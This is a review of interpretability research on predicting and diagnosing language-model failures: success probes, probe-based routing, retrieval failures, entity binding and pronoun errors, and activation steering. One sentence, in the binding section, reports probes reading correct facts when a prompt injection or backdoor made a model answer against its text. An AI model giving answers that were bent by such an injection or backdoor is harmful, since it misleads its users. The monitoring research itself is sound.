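Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Already Knows*, trained a predictor on the hidden states of whole answers, although it needs only the prompt when in use. They treat generation as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. In practice, the state sₜ is the last layer's hidden state at token t. A value function V assigns each state the expected quality of the finished answer:

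V(sₜ) = γ · E[V(sₜ₊₁)] before the last token

V(sₜ) = reward for the answer at the last token

E is the average over possible continuations, and γ is a discount factor. A two-layer neural network learns V by the temporal-difference method. At each token before the last, training moves the network's estimate towards γ times its estimate for the next token. At the last token, training moves the estimate towards the reward. Information about the outcome spreads back to the prompt this way. For a new question, the network computes V(s₀) from the prompt alone, and the question counts as easy if the value exceeds a threshold.

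For the ground truth, a question counted as easy only if the model answered it correctly in all three attempts. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, the AUROC was 0.94 on MMBench, a broad set of questions about images, but 0.73 on StrategyQA and 0.67 on GSM8K. The method beat five alternatives on nearly every measure. These alternatives included asking the model how hard the question was and checking whether repeated answers agreed.

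The alternatives tested included two language models fine-tuned to judge a question's difficulty, but no simple baseline such as word frequencies or question length. MMBench mixes many types of task, so a predictor could score well by recognising the types on which the model tends to fail. It is also unclear whether the value function is necessary, because the paper doesn't compare it with a simple probe trained on the prompt and the final outcome. The ablations vary the number of attempts, the number of earlier states the predictor uses, and the method of extracting answers. If γ is below 1, every extra token also lowers the value, so V(s₀) reflects the expected length of the answer as well as its quality.

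Zhu and colleagues used the estimate to save computation by sampling repeatedly only on questions labelled hard. They report the highest accuracy on the three datasets they tested, using a similar number of tokens or fewer.

### From trivia to mathematics

A probe that had found a general sign of success should work on kinds of question it was not trained on. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested this with six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. At the last token of each question, they computed the mean hidden state for questions the model answered correctly and the mean for those it answered wrongly. The difference between the two means gives a direction w, and a new question with hidden state h gets the score

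score = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the means. They found the direction on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and applied it unchanged to other datasets. As a baseline, they trained a classifier on text embeddings, which are vectors from a separate model that represent the meaning of the question. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

| Test questions | Hidden-state direction | Text embeddings |
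|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On TriviaQA itself, the text classifier did better for five of the six models. On other factual questions, predictions from the hidden states were usually much better. Questions that some models answered with "I don't know" had especially low scores, so the direction may reflect something like confidence.

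The direction barely predicted success on GSM8K, but it did predict success on sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?". Arithmetic as such is therefore not the obstacle, although Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models represent correctness differently for facts and for arithmetic. Unlike these sums, GSM8K problems require several steps.

Despite the GSM8K result, a model's activations seem to partly predict success on mathematics, though along a different direction from success on trivia. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, probes trained on GSM8K reached AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.78 on that dataset. Probes trained on MATH scored 0.69 to 0.73 on GSM8K for six of the seven model configurations, but only 0.52 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

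*Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Chechik and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger text baseline for mathematics. The task was to predict whether written step-by-step reasoning would lead to the right answer, on test sets where half the answers were correct. Before the first token, a small neural network on the hidden states was right 60.0% to 76.4% of the time, compared with 53.5% to 69.1% for BERT, which received only the text. The hidden states' lead ranged from 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points. Answers were limited to 512 tokens, so some failures may be answers that were cut off. If so, the network could have been predicting answer length.

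A baseline can also outperform a probe when the test material changes. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested models on writing conclusions from a set of premises. Four features, including the number of premises and prompt length, predicted correctness on the transfer test better than any probe on the hidden states before the answer.

### The question or the model

A probe that predicts success may be detecting that a question is hard for language models in general, or that this particular model lacks something it needs to answer it. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, the success probe predicted GPT-OSS's failures better than human difficulty did, and the researchers take this as evidence for a model-specific notion of difficulty. But a question can be hard for most language models without being hard for people, so it would be more informative to test whether a different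 model's hidden states predict the failures equally well.

Probes can often predict one model's success from another model's hidden states. In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on the hidden states of the prompt. Using states from Qwen3.5-122B, the probes predicted the success of eleven large models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.91. For targets with open weights, another model's states sometimes predicted success better than the target's own.

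This is compatible with a result from Zhu and colleagues, whose value function did no better than chance when they trained it on one model's hidden states and applied it to another's. Two models can represent the same information along different directions, so a probe fitted to one won't necessarily work on the other. Varshney and colleagues trained a new probe for each source of hidden states.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's states contain information about its own success that other models' states lack. Using three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found that a model's own states had little or no advantage over another model's on the full test sets. However, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so one model's states could be used to predict another's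 success. The researchers therefore scored the same probes only on questions where one model succeeded and the other failed.

On those factual questions, a model's own states predicted its success about 5% better than another model's states did. The advantage grew from the early and middle layers onwards, which fits with the model retrieving a fact it may or may not have stored. In mathematics, a model's own states still had no consistent advantage at any depth. This suggests that a mathematics probe mostly measures how hard the question is for models of this type, while a probe on factual questions also measures something specific to the individual model.

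Another limitation of a probe on the prompt is that it gives every attempt at the same question the same score. It may predict that a model will fail three attempts in ten, but it cannot predict which three. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, tested whether the first few tokens of an answer help predict which attempts will fail. On mathematics problems with 256 answers each, a probe on the first four answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.849 across answers pooled from all the problems. Among answers to the same problem, its AUROC was 0.496, which is chance. A probe trained to distinguish answers to the same problem reached at most 0.556 on average, and most of the signal came from three of the 22 problems. A probe that scores well early in the answer may therefore still be measuring the question's difficulty.

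### Choosing between models

Even if a probe says more about the question than about the model, it can help decide which model should answer. A router is a program that makes this choice. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, it selects the model with the highest value of

p − λ · cost

where p is the probe's estimate of the probability of success, cost is the model's average cost rescaled to between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much the user cares about cost. Suppose a small model has p = 0.80 and cost 0.2, and a large one has p = 0.92 and cost 1.0. At λ = 0.1, the values are 0.78 and 0.82, so the large model answers. At λ = 0.2, they are 0.76 and 0.72, so the small one does. The choice flips at λ = 0.15, where the gain of 0.12 in p is worth exactly the extra cost of 0.8.

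The researchers routed problems between Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and the three settings of GPT-OSS-20B. On MATH, the router matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS at high effort for about 70% lower cost. But much of this saving doesn't require a probe. Running GPT-OSS at medium effort cost $11.78 for the test set, 71% less than the $40.00 for high effort, and reached 91.4% accuracy. Compared with medium effort, one setting of the router was 0.3 percentage points more accurate and cost 12% less.

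The paper reports that the router matched the best model's accuracy on AIME 2025 (93.3%) at a 37% lower cost, although the dollar amounts it gives, $1.15 and $1.75, work out to 34%. The test has 30 questions, so a single different answer would change the accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. The researchers found the λ that matched the best model by trying many values on the test questions, whereas a user would have to choose λ in advance. On GSM8K, the router reached 94.5% for $0.47, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone reached the same accuracy for $0.43.

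Using one average cost per model is another weakness, because the length of a reasoning model's answers varies. In *Scout Before You Route*, Milios and Pal (2026) found that a model's 90th-percentile output length on LiveCodeBench was 11 to 121 times its 10th-percentile length. They predicted both success and output length for five candidate models from the prompt states of a single small model, Qwen3-4B. Compared with using each candidate's median length, this cut costs by 9% to 33% at equal accuracy on eight of nine datasets. Knowing the true lengths in advance would have cut them by 29% to 61%.

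On most of the mathematics and programming datasets, Milios and Pal did about as well by inferring answer length from the predicted chance of success as by training a probe directly on length, because harder problems had longer answers. On MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge questions, the length probe saved a further 18%. Apparently, a model can write a long answer to a knowledge question even when it is unlikely to get the question wrong.

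Hidden states seem to help a router most with new kinds of questions, as in the trivia experiments. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) withheld each type of task in turn and routed its questions according to the 100 most similar training questions. The router's score was its average success minus a penalty for cost. On the RouterBench collection, the router scored 0.701 when it measured similarity with hidden states from Qwen2.5-7B and 0.662 with text embeddings, which was no better than always using the best single model. The hidden states more often matched questions that needed the same form of answer, such as multiple choice, while the embeddings tended to match topics. Torti and colleagues found that this accounts for only part of the gain.

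## Relevant passages that a model encodes but does not use

Chatbots often use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches the web or a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt. The model can still answer wrongly even with the information it needs. Of 2,758 answers that failed an exact-match test in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026), 1,510 came after the model had received every paragraph it needed, although some of these were probably correct answers in different words.

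Three failures can produce such an error. The model may not locate the relevant passage, or it may locate the passage without using it. Stored knowledge may also override the passage, as when a model names a company's former chief executive even though the prompt names the current one. An override can happen whether or not the model has located the passage, so whether the model locates a passage and whether it uses it need to be tested separately.

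### Probing for a passage's position

Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, studied the location of relevant information in the prompt using three older models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B). In one task, the prompt lists 100 pairs of random identifiers, and the model must return the partner of a given identifier. In the other, the prompt contains 30 documents, only one of which answers the question.

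The researchers placed the relevant pair or document at 11 positions, from first to last, which gave them 110,000 prompts per task. For every layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the position from the hidden state of the prompt's last token. With 11 possible labels, the probe has a weight vector w and a constant b for each position k:

P(position k) = exp(wₖ·h + bₖ) / Σ exp(wⱼ·h + bⱼ), summed over all positions j

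Guessing would be right 9% of the time. The test prompts contained none of the pairs or documents from the training prompts.

On the identifier task, the best layer's probe identified the pair's position almost perfectly wherever the pair was, even when the model answered wrongly. On the document task, the best probe was more accurate than the model's answers at every position. Lu and colleagues plot this gap but don't state its size. The gap is the minimum share of questions on which the probe was right and the model was wrong. For example, if a probe is right on 80% of questions and the model on 60%, that share is at least 20% and could be as high as 40%.

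However, the probe's accuracy and the model's accuracy measure different abilities. The probe chooses among 11 positions, while the model has to write out a 36-character identifier or find the answer within a document. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may encode where a document is and still fail to use its content to produce an answer.

The probe may also respond to something other than relevance. This is unlikely on the identifier task, because all the pairs are random and only the question determines which one is relevant. But a relevant document may share more words with the question than the other documents do. The supporting-fact clusters in BERT had the same problem. *Causal Tongue-Tie* tests its probes more strictly. Their readings must reverse when a small edit to the evidence reverses the correct answer, and control directions must stay at chance.

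Probes found information in the middle of the prompt at later layers than information elsewhere. In prompts with 35 to 50 documents, answer accuracy was also lower for positions where probes found the information later. Each data point in this comparison is a position, so it doesn't show that any particular error happened because the information became detectable at a later layer.

### One question and ten passages

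Suppose a prompt contains ten numbered passages and asks who the mayor of Northport is. Passage 7 reports that Lena Ortiz took office in March. Passage 3 is about Paul Reed, the mayor of Southport. Sam Hale was the mayor of Northport when the model's training data ended.

An answer check compares the output with "Ortiz". A wrong name suggests where the error came from: "Reed" suggests passage 3, and "Hale" suggests stored knowledge. But the check can't show whether the model located passage 7. A position probe, trained on other questions with the answer in each of the ten positions, can show that, but it can't show whether the model's answer depends on the passage.

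Swapping passages 3 and 7 shows whether their placement matters. After the swap, the passage about Ortiz comes third, so if a probe tracks the relevant passage, its output should change from 7 to 3. The table lists four possible results.

| Original order: probe, answer | After the swap: probe, answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 3, Reed | 7, Reed | The model matches the question to the wrong passage wherever it stands |
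| 3, Reed | 3, Ortiz | The model favors the third place whatever it contains |
| 7, "not stated" | 3, Ortiz | The model locates the passage in both orders but uses it only near the start |
| 7, Hale | 3, Hale | The model locates the passage, but stored knowledge overrides it |

The last explanation requires two more checks. If the model also answers "Hale" without any passages, it has the name in memory. If replacing passage 7 with unrelated text leaves the probabilities of "Ortiz" and "Hale" unchanged, the passage had no effect on the choice between them. The swap also moves the misleading passage about Reed, so it would help to also swap passage 7 with a harmless passage. Because a probe is sometimes wrong, a diagnosis from one question is tentative.

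Training affects how much a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant document appears. *LongCrafter* (2026) placed that document at five positions among 20 documents. As it moved towards the end, accuracy fell to about 71% for a version of Llama 3.1 8B and 40% for a version of Qwen2.5 7B, each trained on an earlier dataset. Versions trained on LongCrafter's data had near-perfect accuracy at every position.

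### Scores for retrieved text and stored knowledge

Sun, Zang and colleagues (*ReDeEP*, 2024) tried to measure how much an answer draws on the retrieved text and how much on stored knowledge. They estimated the first from attention heads and the second from feed-forward blocks, which are thought to store the network's knowledge.

The external context score starts from one attention head and one generated token n. The method takes the 10% of retrieved tokens to which the head gives the most weight and averages their last-layer hidden states into a vector e. The score is the cosine similarity between e and the generated token's own last-layer state:

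context score = cos(e, h(L, n))

The parametric knowledge score compares two states within one layer: m(l, n), just before the feed-forward block, and h(l, n), just after it. The logit lens and the softmax function turn each state into a distribution p over the vocabulary, and the score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions:

knowledge score = JSD(p(m(l, n)), p(h(l, n)))

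For detection, Sun and colleagues use the context scores of selected heads that tend to copy tokens, and the knowledge scores of selected feed-forward blocks in later layers. They add up each kind of score, multiply each total by a fitted weight, subtract the context total from the knowledge total, and average the result over the answer. A high value suggests that the answer makes statements the retrieved text doesn't support.

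The table shows the AUROC for detecting unsupported answers on two datasets. The ReDeEP results are from its token-based version, which did better than the version that works with chunks of text. The alternatives include checks by other language models and probes on hidden states.

| Model | RAGTruth, ReDeEP | RAGTruth, best alternative | Dolly, ReDeEP | Dolly, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
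| Llama 2 7B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

Sun and colleagues also examined whether unsupported answers come from a failure to locate the evidence. In 77.5% of such cases, GPT-4o, acting as judge, found that Llama 2 7B had attended to the right part of the text. The researchers conclude that the model usually loses the information after attending to it. The paper gives no matching figure for supported answers, so we can't tell whether attention was worse for unsupported ones. *Magnifying What Matters* (2026) makes this comparison for vision-language models that read text from images, and finds that the models attended to the evidence almost as well when their answers were wrong as when they were right.

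The scores may not measure what their names suggest. Sun and colleagues identified questions that Llama 2 7B could answer without documents, and compared its supported answers to those questions with its unsupported answers. The knowledge score was lower for the questions whose answers the model had stored. A high score therefore can't simply mean the model has recalled a fact, and it is weak evidence of an override in any particular case.

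### Later tests of ReDeEP

*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) reports similar results for ReDeEP on RAGTruth, with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.81 across four models. But the average entropy of the model's token probabilities, which requires no hidden states, came within 0.042 of ReDeEP on all four. The ReDeEP paper had reported an AUROC of only 0.59 for this baseline on both Llama 2 models. On another dataset, HalluRAG, entropy did better than ReDeEP on all three models tested (0.78 to 0.92, compared with 0.68 to 0.79).

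Yeh and colleagues object that ReDeEP's scores correlate with unsupported answers, but nobody had shown that they reflect the model's use of the text. For their own context score, they replace the retrieved documents with random ones and measure how much the next-token probabilities change, which is closer to the replacement test in the Northport example. Combined with a logit-lens score for stored knowledge, this score gave AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99 on HalluRAG and 0.74 to 0.86 on RAGTruth.

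Wrong citations are harder for ReDeEP to detect. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) applied its two scores to reports by Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B and obtained AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the model and the classifier. They also measured the length of the vector that each feed-forward block adds to the residual stream. These vectors were longer for correct citations, whereas ReDeEP associates strong feed-forward activity with errors. The two measures of feed-forward activity differ, and the data included only about 100 wrong citations per model, but the result is still evidence against treating such activity as a general sign of failure.

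A detector of this kind can also work without the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) uses other models to read the finished text. It combines scores modelled on ReDeEP's with further features, and reports a higher AUROC than ReDeEP does. Yeh and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B detected errors in Llama 3 8B's answers at least as well as Llama 3 8B did. These detectors presumably register a mismatch between the answer and its source, which is useful for flagging errors but doesn't show how the model that wrote the answer went wrong.

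### Failures after the passage has been found

Some tests of whether a model has located the relevant text don't need a probe. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, asked models to recite evidence word for word from prompts that had the evidence at the start, the question at the end and irrelevant text in between. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited the material without error for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy at solving them was 24.2% lower than with short prompts. Accuracy also fell when the researchers masked the irrelevant text so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question.

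In one example, the prompt gives x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, followed by 25,000 spaces. The model's written solution states that x2 equals 100, but three steps later it states that the value of x2 is missing. A position probe could have been perfectly accurate here without revealing this error. However, the model recited and solved in separate runs, so a successful recitation doesn't prove that it accessed the same text while solving the problem.

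In newer models, too, many failures seem to occur after the model has located the relevant passage. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of medical notes, one with an error and one without. On one dataset, the models pointed to the erroneous sentence in an average of 70% of the pairs they misjudged. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) sorted errors automatically by type. When the prompt for Qwen3-14B contained only the retrieved evidence, 38% of the answers on a controlled benchmark were classified as failures to convert the evidence into an answer, and none as failures to locate it.

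Part of the problem may be a bias towards certain answers. *When Long Contexts Break Logic* reports that, in three open models, evidence hardly affects the decision in early layers and strongly affects it only in late ones. On several types of logical inference, correcting the rule that turns the model's scores into a decision raised accuracy to between 0.83 and 0.93. The correction needed depended on where the evidence was in the prompt.

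*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on outdated answers. It studies facts that changed after the models' training. When Gemma 4 31B had to find the relevant page through a search tool, it endorsed the outdated version of 14 out of 50 claims about sports, each time without having opened a page. It made no such errors when the page was already in the prompt. For the much smaller Qwen3 8B, putting the page in the prompt only reduced the errors from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49.

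To study the remaining errors, Walters and colleagues used questions about footballers who had changed clubs. They ranked the old and new clubs at every layer with the logit lens and a related method. When Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly, the new club still ranked higher at first in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the final layers. In Gemma 4 31B's failures, the old club led throughout. On average, the page raised the new club's score even in failed cases, but it lowered the old club's score much less than in successful ones.

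This looks like stored knowledge overriding the passage, but the experiment can't establish that. The prompt also included a fact sheet that named the old club, so the model could have taken the wrong answer from there. Walters and colleagues note that they did not test the mechanism causally, for instance with activation patching.

### Attempts to correct the failure

Sun and colleagues randomised the attention of 32 copying heads in Llama 2 7B and, separately, multiplied the output of five late feed-forward blocks by ten. Both changes made supported answers less likely, and by more than the same changes to nearby heads and blocks. This shows that the components matter for good answers, but it doesn't show that they caused the bad ones. A second experiment comes closer to testing that by strengthening the copying heads and weakening the feed-forward blocks whenever the detection score was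 high. GPT-4o judged the resulting answers somewhat more truthful.

Two papers found that steering did not correct errors even where probes could detect them. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on medical questions. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tried to steer a model towards recognising hazards it had missed. Neither experiment involved choosing among passages.

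Changing the prompt has produced modest gains. Du and colleagues had GPT-4o recite the evidence and then answer from a new, shorter prompt, which improved its results on a long-context benchmark by up to 4%. Walters and colleagues repeated the full prompt after each page the model opened, which corrected 41 of 157 failed checks in which the model had to find one outdated line in a list of facts. Repeating the prompt puts the question after the evidence and closer to the answer, so it is unclear which change helped.

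## Mix-ups over which entity is meant

A model can use the right passage and still answer wrongly because it attaches a fact to the wrong person or thing. Van Aken and colleagues suggested this as a cause of BERT's errors, but their coreference probe couldn't confirm it for any particular answer. Later experiments on decoder models showed in some detail how they keep entities apart in simple lists, and researchers can sometimes correct a mix-up by changing a hidden state. There is much less evidence about how models handle pronouns in ordinary text.

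### Coreference and binding

In "The technician called the customer after she had repaired the printer", "she" presumably refers to the technician, which is an example of coreference. Binding is a model's link between an entity and an attribute stated in the prompt. If a prompt says Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, the model has to link Bob to Thailand to answer that Bob lives in Bangkok.

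Most experiments study binding, because a program can generate thousands of binding prompts with known answers. But these tasks only partly test how a model handles pronouns, because they state each pair outright and repeat the entity's name in the question. With a pronoun, the model has to work out who is meant from the grammar, the topic and what is plausible. A model could recall every stated pair correctly and still pick the wrong person for "she".

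*Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) tested some of these influences on five open models, using texts from psychology experiments. In one text, "the metal furniture" refers back to a metal chair that a mechanic kicked many sentences earlier. The researchers measured surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gives to the referring words. In four models, surprisal was lowest when the text's title emphasised the earlier object and the object was close by, and highest when neither was true. People also read such a phrase more slowly if the text mentions a similar object, such as a desk. When the researchers varied this competition, none of the models showed the full pattern expected from people. A list of names and attributes captures few of these influences.

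### How models retrieve a bound entity

The best-known account of binding comes from Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* They propose that the model adds the same abstract tag, a binding identifier, to both members of a pair:

state of entity e in pair k = f(e) + b(k)

state of attribute a in pair k = g(a) + c(k)

Here f(e) and g(a) represent the entity and the attribute themselves, and the vectors b(k) and c(k) mark them as belonging to pair k. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the attribute whose vector marks it as belonging to the same pair as Bob.

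Feng and Steinhardt tested this in LLaMA 30B by swapping the countries' identifiers. They estimated the difference c(1) − c(0) by averaging over 500 samples, added it to the hidden states for the first country, and subtracted it from those for the second. If the account is right, the model should then place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Accuracy under the original pairing fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. When they also swapped the people's identifiers, the two changes cancelled out and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Swapping the positions of the hidden states also changed little, so the identifiers are not simply positions in the text.

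The experiment also suggests how a mix-up might arise. When Feng and Steinhardt gave two pairs identifiers that were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. The hidden states still represented the people and countries, but the model could no longer match each person to the right country. However, they created this confusion artificially, and they also found a question-answering task on which the model uses a different mechanism.

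The account is more complicated for long lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that models combine three ways of retrieving an entity. Suppose one prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. A second prompt pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers take the last token's hidden state from the second prompt, at the layer just before retrieval, and insert it into the first. Each mechanism then predicts a different answer.

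| Mechanism | Information in the inserted state | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The answer is in the second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | The answer belongs with "Ann" | Ale |
| Reflexive | The answer is the token "pie" | Pie |

In Gemma 2 2B, with 20 groups of entities in the prompt, the positional mechanism determined the output at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of outputs in the middle. Many of the other outputs there were entities from groups near the indicated position, so the positional signal seems to be less precise in the middle. The lexical and reflexive signals are more precise and usually compensate.

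Gur-Arieh and colleagues then fitted a formula that predicts the model's output probabilities by adding up the three signals. Its predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the real ones, where 1 means identical. A formula that used only the exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from assigning every entity the same probability. When the researchers put up to 10,000 tokens of filler text between the groups, the lexical signal weakened and the positional one became even less precise in the first half of the prompt. This could explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts. But the percentages come from runs in which the researchers made the signals indicate different entities. In an ordinary run all three should indicate the same entity, so the percentages don't measure how often models confuse neighbouring entities.

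If bindings have a consistent form, a probe should be able to read them. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024) first uses probes to identify names and attributes from individual tokens, then pairs those whose states are similar in the subspace that carries binding. From a text about a nurse named Greg and a physicist named Laura, the method recovers who has which job. The probes were trained on simple templates but also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. They still recovered the stated facts when a prompt injection, a backdoor or gender bias led the model to answer in a way that contradicted the text. In those cases, the error apparently arose after the model had formed the correct binding.

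### Pronoun errors

The most direct study of pronouns is *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* by Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026). In its prompts, a technician goes by "they", a customer goes by "she", and the model must choose the technician's pronoun in a final sentence. People make almost no errors on this task, but in earlier tests, adding one sentence about a second person lowered models' accuracy by 34%.

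The wrong answer itself gives a clue to its cause. "She" suggests that the model repeated the most recent pronoun, and "he" suggests a stereotype about technicians. To test whether hidden states carry these influences separately, the researchers learned a rotation R of the hidden state for each one, so that a few of the rotated coordinates carry its information. They then replaced those coordinates in one prompt with the values from another and rotated the state back:

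new state = R⁻¹ (selected coordinates from R·h₂, the others from R·h₁)

For example, if the selected coordinates carry the stereotype, the model should now output the pronoun that is stereotypical for the occupation in the second prompt. In six models, the output matched these predictions in 60% to 100% of cases at the best layer for each influence. The coordinates for correct binding and stereotype overlapped, while the recency coordinates were clearly distinct from the others.

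A formula combining recency, stereotypes and correct binding matched the output probabilities of ten models with a similarity of 0.915 to 0.995. Trinley and colleagues describe this as accounting for 91% to 99.5% of the models' behavior, but the measure is lenient, since the formula still scored 0.856 to 0.985 with recency alone. Leaving out correct binding lowered the score by at most 0.024 and sometimes raised it, so the researchers conclude that the models rely mainly on recency and stereotypes.

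This conclusion is hard to reconcile with their experiment on attention heads. In OLMo-2 1B, switching off 11 heads that retrieve an occupation together with its pronoun lowered accuracy from 94% to 16%, while switching off random heads lowered it by 7 points. As Trinley and colleagues suggest, these heads may serve both binding and stereotypes, but correct answers depend on them. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) also identifies two heads in layer 23 that strongly affect the choice of pronoun and attend to the entities it could refer to.

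The prompts in the pronoun study come from templates with at most one sentence about another person, and the only pronouns are "he", "she" and "they". The study also explains average behavior and doesn't offer a test to determine why a model chose the wrong pronoun in a given text.

### Correct bindings behind wrong answers

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on individual binding errors. Its prompts list eight entities, each paired with a one-word task, followed by 64 random tokens and a query such as "The task for the clerk is:". Each prompt uses new pairs, so a model can't answer from stored knowledge. An answer counts as correct if the right word has the highest logit among 25 possible tasks.

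The researchers tested 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. For each run, they fitted linear probes on 200 prompts, used another 200 to choose the layer, and tested on a final 200. Each probe received the hidden state of the query's last token and predicted the correct task. Random guessing among the eight tasks in the prompt would be right 12.5% of the time.

Across the 14 models with enough errors to measure, the probe's accuracy on prompts that the model answered wrongly was about 32%, which exceeded this baseline by an average of 0.196 (95% interval 0.101 to 0.296). The probe was most accurate on OPT-1.3B, at 65%, and fell below the baseline on two of the smallest models.

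*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a higher figure for a related task with competing variables. When the model chose the wrong candidate, a probe on the final layer identified the right one 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

A probe could exceed the baseline without detecting any binding if it responded to something else about the list, such as which task came last. Ravulapalli and colleagues therefore kept the list the same and asked about each of its eight entities in turn. A probe that responds only to the list must give the same answer every time, so it would be right for one query in eight. The probes exceeded this rate by 0.371 on average, and in 15 of the 16 models. Their output therefore depends on which entity the query names. This control includes queries the models answered correctly, so it validates the probe in general but doesn't confirm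 its reading of any particular error.

The researchers also used the probe to detect errors. Its confidence alone is a poor guide, because the probe can be confidently right when the model is wrong. They therefore gave the confidence a sign:

score = +confidence if the probe and the model give the same answer

score = −confidence if they give different answers

If the probe assigns 0.9 to "repair" and the model answers "repair", the score is 0.9. If the model answers "deliver" instead, the score is −0.9, which marks a likely error. If the probe were less certain and assigned only 0.3 to "repair", the same disagreement would give a score of −0.3.

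Averaged over the 16 models, this signed disagreement score had a higher AUROC than three alternatives that require only the model's output. The table shows the differences.

| Alternative | Advantage of the signed score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the model's two highest logits | 0.079 | 0.036 to 0.126 |
| Agreement among 16 sampled answers | 0.065 | 0.016 to 0.117 |
| Entropy of the model's probabilities for the 25 tasks | 0.025 | −0.025 to 0.078 |

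The comparison with entropy is inconclusive. The signed score did better in nine models and worse in seven, with differences ranging from +0.205 for OPT-1.3B to −0.133 for Pythia-410M. Entropy has the practical advantage of not requiring labelled prompts to train a probe.

### Repairing the answer

Ravulapalli and colleagues then steered the models towards the probe's answer. They computed the mean hidden state μ for each task from the training prompts. For a new prompt, they changed the state h at the query's last token to

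h + 0.5 · ‖h‖ · (μ(probe's answer) − μ(model's answer)) / ‖μ(probe's answer) − μ(model's answer)‖

and ran the remaining layers again. If the two answers agree, the hidden state stays as it was. The method never uses the correct answer for the prompt it is repairing.

The prompts contained six pairs and 256 distractor tokens. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by an average of 0.168 (95% interval 0.066 to 0.280). The table also shows the share of errors corrected by steering in a random direction of the same size, and by steering towards the true answer instead of the probe's answer.

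| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors corrected | Random direction | True answer as target | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.323 | 0.752 | 67% | 8% | 94% | 93% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.323 | 0.693 | 65% | 7% | 88% | 79% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.487 | 0.760 | 63% | 3% | 96% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.472 | 29% | 6% | 54% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.320 | 0.415 | 31% | 5% | 94% | 64% |
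| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.247 | 0.287 | 10% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 0.887 | 0.907 | 38% | 4% | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.890 | 0.897 | 52% | 18% | 100% | 94% |

The random direction corrected few errors, so the improvement isn't just the result of disturbing the model. The column for the true answer helps explain why the repair sometimes fails. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, steering toward the right target corrected 94% of the errors, so the main problem was the probe. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, even the right target corrected only 18%, which suggests that the hidden state at this layer and position has little influence on the answer.

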